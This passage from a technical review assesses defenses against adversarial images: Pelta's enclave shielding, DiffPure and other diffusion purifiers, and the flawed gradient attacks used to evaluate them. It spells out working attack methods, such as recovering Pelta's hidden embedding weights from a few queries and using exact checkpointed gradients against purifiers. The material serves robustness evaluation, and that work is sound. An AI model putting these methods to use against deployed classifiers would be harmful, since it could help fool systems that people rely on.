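1. The enclave receives the image and computes $u$. The weights of $b$ and its derivatives $J_b$ never leave.
2. The ordinary processor takes $u$ and runs the visible layers.
3. The backward pass returns through the visible layers as far as $\delta$. Only the enclave can complete the last step to the pixels.

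Putting a layer from the middle of the network in secure hardware wouldn't hide the gradient. Training needs correct gradients in every layer, so the correct gradient would reappear in unprotected memory on the input side of the protected layer.

The attacker can still read the visible weights and $\delta$. Pelta's published algorithm lists $u$ as hidden, but a later discussion of running costs describes $u$ leaving the enclave, which it must do because the next layer runs outside.

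To attack Pelta, Queyrut's team replaced $J_b^{\top}$ with a transposed convolution, which uses a small grid of weights to stretch $\delta$ to the size of the image. This attack has the form of BPDA, but BPDA worked elsewhere because the replacement resembled the real step. The transposed convolution lacks that resemblance because its weights were random and were not fitted to imitate the hidden layers.

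### Results with and without the shield

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber ran the larger evaluation in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023). They simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attack. They tested vision transformers (ViT) and two families of convolutional networks (ResNet and BiT) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using five standard gradient attacks. Each test used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack is 100%. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for two of the attacks at a limit of 0.031.

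| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | Auto-PGD, no shield | Auto-PGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2.1% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-164 | 0.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

On ImageNet, with twice the perturbation limit, shielding raised ViT-L/16's accuracy under Auto-PGD from 0.0% to 86.5%. The shielded part takes up about 15 MB, or 1.34% of the model.

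The convolutional networks did worse because their first layers keep the layout of the image. Each entry of $\delta$ still corresponds to a particular place in the image, so even random stretching puts it roughly in the right position. That was enough for the attack to succeed on about 40% of the images. ViT's first layer mixes all the pixels of a patch together, and random weights can't undo the mixing.

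The attack also shows one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. For four of the six CIFAR-10 models, a single-step attack broke more shielded images than 20 steps of PGD did. This is expected because the defense is meant to hide the gradient, but it confirms that the search was poor.

Queyrut and colleagues also shielded a pair of models, choosing between them at random for each image. They attacked the pair with the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which adds the two models' gradients together.

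| Shielded part (CIFAR-10) | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R101x3 | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 98.9%, so the attack on the fully shielded pair did no better than noise. But the same stretched gradient had caused errors on a fifth of the images when only BiT was shielded. Adding ViT's useless gradient probably drowned out BiT's useful one. An attacker could ignore ViT and run Auto-PGD on BiT alone. If the resulting images did not fool ViT, the pair's accuracy would drop to about 78%, judging by the first table.

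### Limited time and no prior knowledge

Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that BPDA is a fundamental problem for defenses that mask gradients. They argue that this attacker is limited by having little time and few passes before the server replaces the model, and no prior knowledge of the hidden weights. The only remaining option would be to train a stand-in, which they expect to become harder as the hidden part grows. They leave both this and the use of public weights to future work.

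For the vision transformers, the attacker doesn't need to train anything. The enclave cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch $p_i$ by a matrix $E$, and adds a fixed vector $c_i$ for its position:

$$u_i = p_iE + c_i$$

A blank image reveals every $c_i$. Subtracting these from the output for any other image leaves $p_iE$. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels in three colors, $E$ has 768 rows, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches. Four images of random noise supply 784 patches, enough to solve for $E$ exactly. These five passes through the enclave would give the attacker the true gradient, and therefore the 1.2% in the first table instead of the 99.2%. This calculation is based on the published design and assumes that the attacker can read $u$. Neither Pelta paper tests it.

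Queyrut and colleagues expected that hiding two learned steps would prevent this kind of recovery, because an attacker couldn't tell them apart. But the position vector is constant, so it drops out of the derivative and the attacker doesn't need to separate the steps. BiT's hidden convolution is also linear in the pixels. The ResNets add a ReLU, so an attacker would have to solve for the weights using only the positive outputs.

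Five passes also fit easily within the time limit. The researchers' settings for Auto-PGD list 5,000 queries, so their evaluation already assumed an attacker with time to make many. The limit also applies only during training, and the researchers expect devices to keep using Pelta afterward, when the server may no longer be replacing the model. *Amulet* (2025), a later design that shields models on users' devices, assumes that the owner can run any number of inputs.

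Public weights undermine the second limit. Designers often start from a pretrained model that anyone can download, and fine-tuning may change its first layers only slightly. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used public weights to attack several partial shields, though not Pelta. The attack filled the hidden layers with weights from a public model, copied the visible layers, and trained the result on the target's outputs for a small number of queries. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with its first four layers hidden, the copy reached 93.94% accuracy, compared with 95.91% with nothing hidden and 19.88% with everything hidden.

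Adversarial images made on such copies also fooled the targets. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model a designer would have to hide, starting from the input, before these images worked no better than against a fully enclosed model. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the designer would have to hide the whole model. In the other three, the designer would have to hide between 56% and 76% of the computation.

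Queyrut and colleagues point out that a defender can avoid this by training the first layers from scratch. That would remove the public starting point, but someone could still solve for $E$.

An attacker can also ignore the hidden layers and use only the model's answers, with gradient-free search or a substitute model. Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks. An attacker can always ignore Pelta's visible layers too, so Pelta can be no more robust than the same model with every layer inside the enclave. Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested that stricter arrangement in *TEE-X*. They compressed the transformer DeiT-Base from 327 MB to about 13 MB so that all of it could run inside TrustZone, and it lost 0.33 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their security test on the same kind of model, a white-box attack succeeded 99.40% of the time and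 a black-box attack 60.00%. The models and attack settings differ from Pelta's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if an attack can succeed 60% of the time when every layer is hidden, a success rate of about 1% when only the first layers are hidden probably reflects a weak attack.

### Keys and undisclosed designs

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender may rely on a secret key but not on a secret design. A key is a random value that its owner can replace quickly, and a leaked key exposes only what it protected. A product's design is shared by every copy and known to many people. Anyone who takes a copy apart may also learn the design, and then the maker has to build something new. A design can stay secret for years, but its owner can't estimate how long.

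Designers of secure hardware for neural networks generally make the same division between what the attacker knows and what stays secret. *MirageNet* (2026), which disguises the part of a model that runs outside the enclave, cites the principle and keeps only keys, permutations and similar values secret. It assumes that the attacker knows the disguising method, the family of architectures and the public pretrained versions, which is exactly the prior knowledge that Pelta assumes its attacker lacks.

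Pelta respects the principle in one way, since its designers published the method and the code. The secret is a set of weights, which an enclave can protect much better than Guo and colleagues could protect the details of their quilting process. But weights make a poor key because every participant's device holds the same ones, so extracting them from one device exposes them for every device. They may also be close to public values, and the defender can't replace them with random numbers without ruining the model.

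Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and hard to extract. Pelta's weights also do poorly on these two conditions. Training replaces the weights, but usually in small steps, so an attacker's estimate of them from last week may still be useful. The calculation for the vision transformers suggests that an attacker can extract the weights through queries.

Zhang and colleagues' TEESlice design comes closer to using a real key. It leaves a public model in the open and puts everything trained on private data in the enclave. Single-use random masks protect the values that pass between the two. Adversarial images made on copies of these models succeeded between 1% and 27% of the time, about as often as against fully enclosed models. So enforced secrecy can remove the advantage of seeing part of a model, at least against an attacker with few queries, but the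 attacker can still do anything that black-box access allows.

### When an approximation breaks the threat model

If a researcher attacked Pelta using $E$ taken from the server's files, Queyrut and colleagues could fairly object that the attacker in the threat model has no access to $E$. They could make the same objection to an attack that spies on the enclave from outside, since they explicitly exclude these side channels.

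Such attacks do exist for other hardware. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered every first-layer weight of a small network inside an Intel SGX enclave. They counted the instructions the processor ran, which revealed when the input to an exponential function crossed a known threshold, about 88.72. If an input of 3.2164 reaches the threshold, the hidden weight is $88.72168/3.2164\approx27.58$. The attack needed about 20 queries per weight. It wouldn't work directly on Pelta's transformers, whose hidden layers contain no such function. Even if it did, it would refute only the assumption that the enclave is impregnable, not the claim made under that assumption.

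An attacker who estimates $E$ from chosen images and the values that leave the enclave stays within the threat model. Pelta lets participants run the model on their own inputs, and their devices handle the outputs in open memory. The estimate may match the hidden matrix to many decimal places, but the attacker still obtains it without the enclave access that the threat model forbids.

Public weights are a harder case because Queyrut and colleagues assume that the attacker has no prior knowledge, so their claim doesn't cover an attack that uses such weights. But a defender can't keep public weights secret. If the first layers came from a public model, the assumption is false for that deployment, and the claim doesn't apply to it. If the defender trained those layers from scratch, the assumption may hold, and an attacker who knew the weights anyway would have to explain how.

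Pelta's shield doesn't change the model's outputs, so images made with full access to ViT-L/16 will fool the shielded copy exactly as often as the open one. Pelta can only make such images harder for a participant to find, and in a federation one participant who finds them can use them against all the others.

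## DiffPure and the first dispute over its gradients

Pelta's designers tried to keep the gradient away from the attacker. DiffPure, a purifier from 2022, is differentiable at every step, and its designers let the attacker compute the gradient. But this computation takes a lot of memory, and the method they used to save memory weakened their own attack.

### How DiffPure purifies an image

A diffusion model learns to predict random noise added to photographs. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean images before classification. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had done the same with older generative models. DiffPure first adds enough noise to mask an adversarial change, then uses the model to restore an ordinary photograph.

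The first step mixes the submitted image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

As time runs from 0 to 1, the image goes from having no noise to being almost entirely noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0. The designer chooses the stopping time $t^*$. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mainly used 0.1, which multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, and on that scale a limit of 8/255 on adversarial changes becomes 0.063. The typical noise in a pixel is therefore about five times the largest adversarial change.

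The second step runs the learned process backward from $t^*$ to 0:

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the first process adds noise, $s_\theta$ is a neural network that estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and $d\bar w$ is fresh random noise. The program approximates this equation with 100 steps of length 0.001 and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

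Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases. But noise also destroys the features that identify the object. When they raised the noise level $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while robust accuracy under BPDA rose from 77.43% to 81.40%. Because the proof concerns whole distributions, it doesn't guarantee that a restored image still belongs to its original class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) make this point in *NADD*, which proposes a later purifier.

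Nie and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the defense. Against AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 65.24%.

### Four ways to get a gradient

*DiffAttack*, a 2023 attack on these purifiers, lists three obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use, and randomness. Averaging over noise draws reduces the randomness problem. To save memory, an attacker can choose among several ways of computing the gradient.

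| Method | What the attacker computes | Cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity approximation | The classifier's gradient at the purified image | One complete purification per draw, but little memory | Ignores how the purifier alters a small change |
| Adjoint method | A second equation that carries the gradient back through the process | Constant memory, but extra network evaluations | Numerical error in retracing the process |
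| Surrogate process | The gradient of a purifier with fewer, longer steps | Memory for the shorter process | The gradient belongs to a slightly different purifier |
| Direct backpropagation | The gradient of every step that ran | Memory that grows with the number of steps | None for the noise drawn, apart from rounding |

Direct backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every network evaluation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory, while DiffPure takes 100.

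Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method. Let $a(t)=\partial L/\partial x(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$, and let $f$ be the part of the backward equation that multiplies $dt$. Then

$$da=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}a\,dt$$

The attacker starts with the purified image and the classifier's gradient at that image, and solves this equation from time 0 back to $t^*$. The solver also recalculates the image at each step, so the attacker doesn't have to store the original path.

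The adjoint method is exact for a continuous process, but the defense runs in finite steps. For example, suppose a process reduces a number $x$ at the rate $x^2$. One step of length 0.1 takes 1 to $1-0.1\times1^2=0.9$, and the derivative of this step is $1-0.2\times1=0.80$. The adjoint method starts from 0.9 and uses the slope there, which gives $1-0.2\times0.9=0.82$. It also recalculates the starting point as $0.9+0.1\times0.9^2=0.981$ instead of 1, so the calculation for any earlier step would start from the wrong value. Shorter steps reduce both errors, but DiffPure has 100 steps over which they can build up.

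Nie and colleagues knew about this risk and tested the adjoint method on one-dimensional Gaussian data, for which a formula gives the true gradient. The error fell steadily as the steps got shorter. But in this example the derivative of $f$ is the same for every $x$, so an error in retracing $x$ can't affect the gradient. The test therefore left out one of the main sources of error in a real network. Nie and colleagues also reduced DiffPure's step length from 0.001 to 0.0001, and robust accuracy barely changed.

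They also ran Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. DiffPure's accuracy was 85.42%, higher than under the white-box attack, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. But randomness also hampers such searches, as Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019, so DiffPure could have passed this test even if its gradients were poor.

### How Lee and Kim tested DiffPure

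Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones, so their surrogate was a version of DiffPure with 20 steps of 0.005, which fits in memory and lets the attacker backpropagate through all of it. They used the surrogate only to find adversarial images, which they then tested on DiffPure with its original step length of 0.001.

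Lee and Kim used the same classifier architecture, perturbation limit and number of images (512) as the original CIFAR-10 test. Their main attack was PGD with 200 steps, averaging over 20 noise draws at each step. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues published the 70.64% figure, and Lee and Kim measured the others.

| Attacker's gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
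|---|---|---|
| Identity approximation | – | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Lee and Kim describe the surrogate's 46.84% as 27.54 points below the accuracy reported with the adjoint method, but that comparison uses their own measurement of 74.38%. The published figure of 70.64% came from AutoAttack, and under AutoAttack the surrogate lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Most of the drop from 70.64% to 46.84% required changing both the gradient and the attack, since PGD with the adjoint gradient was a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack. PGD also ran for 200 steps and the other two attacks for 100, although the extra steps are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the surrogate and the identity approximation.

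They then varied the number of steps in the attacker's version of the purifier. They also tested a variant that adds noise at the start but then follows a deterministic equation, the probability flow ODE. This variant needs only ten steps, so they could backpropagate through the entire defense.

| Defense | Attacker's gradient | Steps in the attacker's version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
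| DiffPure (100 steps) | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Deterministic variant (10 steps) | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Deterministic variant | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |
| Deterministic variant | Direct | 10 | 35.96% |

The deterministic variant gives the clearest evidence against the adjoint method. With the same defense, attack and number of steps, changing only the gradient computation halved accuracy. A four-step surrogate did almost as well as direct backpropagation. For DiffPure itself, accuracy was still falling as the surrogate approached the real process, so 46.84% is also an upper bound.

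Randomness still seems to help, though part of its apparent benefit came from the weaker attack in the original experiments. Nie and colleagues had reported 39.86% for the deterministic variant, 31 points below DiffPure, and suggested that DiffPure's greater randomness explained the difference. In Lee and Kim's tests, the gap was about 11 points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a similar gap between a random sampler and a deterministic one, 47.98% against 37.50%.

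DiffPure also no longer outperformed adversarial training. One adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim found that combining the two defenses reduced robustness, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a different adversarially trained network reduced accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise.

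The attacker doesn't need to know the exact sampler. When the surrogate used a random sampler and the defense a deterministic one, or the reverse, robust accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher than with matching samplers.

On ImageNet, the evidence against DiffPure was weaker. The published robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 was 40.93% under AutoAttack, and Lee and Kim measured 38.71%. But Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, so the small difference doesn't show that the original evaluation was sound. Sun and colleagues used a similar attack and measured 30.34%.

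A later attack, in *ADBM* (2024), lowered the CIFAR-10 figures slightly further. For a larger classifier, Lee and Kim's tests had already lowered the published 71.29% to 51.13%, and the later attack lowered it to 45.83%.

### What BPDA concealed from designers

Lee and Kim found the same problem in other purifiers whose designers had relied on BPDA. Robust accuracy for ADP, a purifier related to diffusion models, fell from 66.91% to 33.48% when they attacked it using its full gradient. Robust accuracy for DISCO, which restores images with a non-diffusion network, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

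GDMP, another diffusion purifier, shows how a weak attack can mislead designers as well as users. Its designers added guidance, which keeps the restored image close to the submitted one. This preserves the object, but it can also preserve the adversarial change. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two measures of closeness:

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
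| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, the three versions look equally robust, so a designer would choose the last for its high accuracy on clean images. The stronger attack breaks that version almost completely.

### Why the identity approximation suits JPEG better

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), BPDA assumes that a purifier brings adversarial images close to clean ones. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how purifiers change clean images. They found that JPEG and simple blurring filters largely preserved the images' structure, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. From this they concluded that the identity function describes diffusion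 purifiers poorly.

Small changes to an image don't by themselves guarantee the right slope, as the earlier examples with rounding showed. The Gaussian example from Nie and colleagues makes the problem with diffusion more precise. If a quantity has variance $\sigma_0^2$ among clean images, their formula for the backward process, multiplied by the $\sqrt{\alpha}$ from the noising step, gives the slope of the complete purifier:

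$$\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}$$

At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so a variance of 1 gives a slope of 0.90, but a variance of 0.01 gives only 0.08. If these quantities are patterns in an image, the purifier keeps most of a change to broad patterns, because they vary a lot between photographs, and removes most of a change to faint, fine patterns, because they vary little. The identity approximation uses a slope of 1 for both, so the attacker wastes effort on fine detail that the purifier removes, as with heavy JPEG compression.

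Real photographs aren't Gaussian, and a diffusion model's response depends on the particular image. The difference from JPEG is also partly one of degree.

Wang and colleagues also report attack results, but these test the explanation only indirectly. They made adversarial images against a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them unchanged on other purifiers. The next table shows how often the images fooled a ResNet-50 behind each purifier at a limit of 4/255.

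| Gradient used to make the images | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without any purifier | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Identity approximation of the three-step purifier | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Actual gradient of the three-step purifier | 82.2% | 63.6% |

The attacker approximated only the three-step purifier as the identity here, not JPEG or DiffPure. Attacks also succeeded more often against JPEG partly because it protects less well, since even an attack that ignored purification fooled it three times as often as DiffPure. Still, using the actual diffusion gradient quadrupled the success rate against DiffPure and raised the rate against JPEG by only half, which fits the explanation.

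Direct attacks are better evidence. When Räber and colleagues attacked JPEG on ImageNet with the identity approximation, accuracy fell to 10.0% at a perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels. When the same approximation was used against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, accuracy was 81.45%. The datasets and classifiers differ, but that probably can't explain the 71-point gap.

### Whether cost justifies BPDA

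Lee and Kim explain that most designers of diffusion purifiers didn't have enough memory to backpropagate through the full process, so they treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. Nie and colleagues tried to compute full gradients, and used BPDA mainly to compare DiffPure with older purifiers. They called this comparison fair because every purifier faced the same attack.

A comparison that uses the same attack on every purifier is still unfair if the attack suits some purifiers better than others. In this comparison, PixelDefend has 9% robust accuracy and DiffPure has 81.40%. PixelDefend keeps every color value close to the original, so the identity approximation is much more accurate for PixelDefend than for DiffPure. The 72-point gap therefore reflects both the purifiers' robustness and how well the attack suits each one.

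BPDA avoids the backward pass through the purifier, but the time it saves is limited because it still has to run all 100 forward steps for every draw. A 20-step surrogate runs 20 steps forward and 20 backward. If a backward step takes about twice as long as a forward one, this takes as long as 60 forward steps, so the surrogate is faster than BPDA as well as more effective. When Wang and colleagues used the same short purifier for both kinds of attack, BPDA took 2.2 minutes per image and the actual gradient took 2.3.

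Direct backpropagation takes a lot of time and memory. Lee and Kim estimate that an experiment with 30 network evaluations per purification would take almost ten days on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, or about 28 minutes for each of their 512 images. This is a burden for a researcher who has to attack hundreds of images to measure accuracy, but someone who wants to fool a classifier may need only one. Even if a designer claimed security only against attackers with limited memory, say 40 GB, the claim would have to cover Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, which fits within that limit and leaves DiffPure classifying fewer than half of the images correctly.

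BPDA remains common in evaluations. Sun and colleagues rely mainly on the surrogate attack but also report results under BPDA. They describe BPDA as designed specifically for diffusion purification, although Athalye and colleagues published it four years before DiffPure. Sun and colleagues measured DiffPure's robustness at 81.90% under BPDA and 47.98% under the surrogate attack. Reporting both does no harm as long as readers use the lower figure as the estimate.

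The memory problem may also disappear as designers make purifiers faster. Nguyen and colleagues use fewer than 38 steps in NADD and say this allows full backpropagation in testing. On ImageNet, their purifier takes about one second per image, compared with four for DiffPure. Designers want that speed for ordinary users, but it also reduces the computation an attacker needs.

Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255, and say that they don't rely on gradient obfuscation. But they conjecture that extra noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If the noise mainly makes those estimates less accurate, an attacker could succeed more often by averaging more draws. With the same surrogate gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was also 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so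 the 44.23% needs a test with long PGD runs before anyone can treat it as a gain in robustness.

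## Exact gradients and repeated draws against purification

Lee and Kim's surrogate attack on DiffPure used the gradient of a purifier with fewer steps than the one under attack. Later attackers computed gradients through every step of the actual purifier, so no one can object that they used a substitute. But the code for these gradients has often contained errors that made purifiers look stronger than they were. DiffPure also draws new noise on every run, so a defender can object that an attack succeeded only because of a lucky draw.

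### How checkpointing saves memory

Differentiating a denoising step with the chain rule requires the values inside the denoising network, which take up nearly all the memory. The images passed between steps are tiny by comparison, and checkpointing stores only those. On the backward pass, the program reruns the last step from its stored input image to recover the network's internal values, computes the gradient, and discards the values. It then does the same for each earlier step, in reverse order.

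Lee and Kim fitted at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB, or about 2 GB per step. At that rate, all 100 steps of DiffPure would need about 200 GB. Checkpointing reduces this by a factor of nearly 100, because the program needs only 2 GB for the step it is rerunning, plus room for the stored images and noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 4 bytes each, so 100 images and the noise from 100 steps take about 2.5 MB for each photograph under attack. Storing only every tenth image would save some of that space, but the program would then have to hold the internal values of ten steps at once, about 20 GB, which makes sense only when the stored states are large.

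Checkpointing requires a second forward pass through the purifier. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that it roughly doubled the running time. On a purifier with 1,500 steps, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, while their method's memory use stayed constant.

Checkpointing also avoids the adjoint method's main error, because it doesn't have to retrace the purifier's path. In the earlier example, the adjoint method started from 0.9 and estimated a slope of 0.82. Checkpointing stores the original value of 1, so it gets the correct slope, 0.80. Du and colleagues compared their gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found differences of about one in a million.

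### Robust accuracy under exact gradients

*DiffAttack* saved memory in a similar way in 2023, by splitting the purification into segments and rerunning each one. Besides seeking a wrong label, its attack had a second goal of pushing the partly denoised images off their usual course. The paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, compared with the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had reported. But Du and colleagues found that its code still relied on the adjoint method for DiffPure, and that because of the second goal, the attack no longer followed the gradient of the classifier's error alone.

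The 2024 attack in *ADBM* used plain PGD with checkpointing and many noise draws. Du and colleagues took the same approach and compared it with older methods. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 noise draws per step. The last column shows the accuracy after averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications of each finished image.

| Attacker's gradient | One purification | Average of 50 |
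|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Identity approximation | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Surrogate process | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 43.53% | 41.76% |

The first and third rows are less certain than the others. The adjoint figures are much higher than the 74.38% that Lee and Kim measured, and they come from few images. A footnote gives the number of images as 100, but the percentages are only possible if it is a multiple of 60. In the surrogate test, accuracy without an attack was 80.00%, compared with about 89% in the exact test. Du and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the surrogate's denoising steps, so they may have scored the attack on a shortened purifier. The 7-to-9-point advantage of exact gradients over the surrogate is therefore only a rough estimate.

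On ImageNet, the exact attack left a ResNet-50 with 24% accuracy on one purification, whereas Lee and Kim's short attack had barely lowered the published accuracy of 40.93%. The exact attack was tested on only 100 images, so the standard error is about 4 points, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Computing requirements are no longer much of an excuse for designers who report only approximate attacks. The CIFAR-10 experiments ran on graphics cards with 12 GB of memory and took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method and about 4 for the surrogate.

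### When noise draws disagree

An exact gradient holds for only one draw of the noise. Attackers usually average gradients over many draws, but Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging can cancel the useful signal. Suppose raising a pixel would fool the classifier on 60% of draws and lowering it would do so on the other 40%. If the first group's gradient is 1 and the second's is −1.5, the average is $0.6\times1-0.4\times1.5=0$, and the attack stops. An attacker who ignored the second group could still succeed on 60% of runs.

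Their attack therefore looks for the largest group of draws on which the same change would fool the classifier. At each step, it estimates how likely each draw is to belong to that group and weights the gradients accordingly. To save time, it computes only the fast part of the gradient, from the classifier back to the purified image, for every draw. It then adds these gradients together and passes the sum back through a single representative purification. This is more accurate than the identity approximation and takes much less computation than differentiating every purification.

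At a perturbation limit of 4/255, their attack reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with ordinary averaging. The main benefit was speed, since their attack needed 26 steps to get most of the way to the best result and PGD needed 125.

### Errors in the gradient code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier implementations of these attacks and found five problems:

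- Too few noise draws. Standard attack software ran the draws one after another, so researchers used few of them and the averaged gradient stayed noisy. The new code runs up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10, in parallel.
- Mismatched times. A widely used equation solver rounds the times at which it calls the denoising network. Checkpointing code that ignores this reruns each step at a slightly different time.
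- Mismatched noise. The rerun should use the same noise as the original run. This hardly matters for DiffPure, where the noise drops out of the derivative, but it can misdirect attacks on guided purifiers.
- Missing guidance. A guided purifier compares the partly denoised image with the submitted one, so the submitted image affects the result by a second route. Basic checkpointing leaves out this route.
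- A faulty surrogate. *DiffHammer*'s code effectively used Lee and Kim's surrogate instead of the exact gradient, and implemented it incorrectly.

Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the submitted image only as guidance. Leaving out that guidance is the most serious fault in an attack on them, because the attack then has no gradient to follow and would fail even if the purifier offered no protection.

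After correcting these faults, Kassis and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks did better than the specialized methods of *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer*. The cancellation that Wang, Fu and colleagues described may therefore have come partly from noisy or faulty gradients. Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 41.76% from the exact attack in the table, because they also changed the scoring to count an image as robust only if it survived several purifications.

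They also dispute the usual explanation that purification works because the purifier returns something close to a natural image. The denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attacker can choose inputs that make it generate images the classifier gets wrong. In their theorem, they describe this as changing the network's weights. The stored weights never change, so the theorem is better read as a statement about which images the attacker can make the purifier produce. In their comparison of purifiers, Wang and colleagues also found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths small changes into a consistent direction.

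### Purifiers that run their own optimization

Some purifiers adjust the submitted image step by step to make it look more natural. If $\mathcal{G}$ measures how unnatural an image looks, the purifier starts with the submitted image $z_0$ and repeats

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{G}(z_t)$$

To attack it, a researcher needs to know how each new image depends on the previous one:

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2\mathcal{G}(z_t)$$

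The second term contains second derivatives because the purifier's step uses a first derivative. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) explains how an evaluation can lose this term by accident. By default, PyTorch returns $\nabla\mathcal{G}$ without a record of how this gradient depends on the image. The attacker's backward pass then treats it as a constant, and the derivative of every step becomes $I$. The program runs without an error and appears to differentiate the whole purifier, but for the update above it computes exactly the identity approximation.

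Suppose each purification step halves a change to some fine pattern and leaves a change to the overall brightness alone. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the pattern change remains, while the brightness change is intact. The faulty gradient gives both changes a slope of 1, so the attacker wastes effort on the fine pattern, as with heavy JPEG compression. Averaging over more noise draws doesn't correct this.

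The search in this case doesn't use information about how the purifier responds to changes in its input, although full access to the code and weights was meant to provide it. The attack looks white-box because the researcher has that access.

The two versions of CLIPure, a purifier built on the image-and-text model CLIP, were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Both fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term and ran AutoAttack at the same limit.

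Their own purifier, TARO, combines denoised versions of the image at several noise levels. Its main result, 88.27% robust accuracy for the two-level version, was measured against PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient. When they ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients computed through the complete optimization, accuracy was 71.09%. A variant that adds a model of adversarial changes had 87.50% accuracy in the same test.

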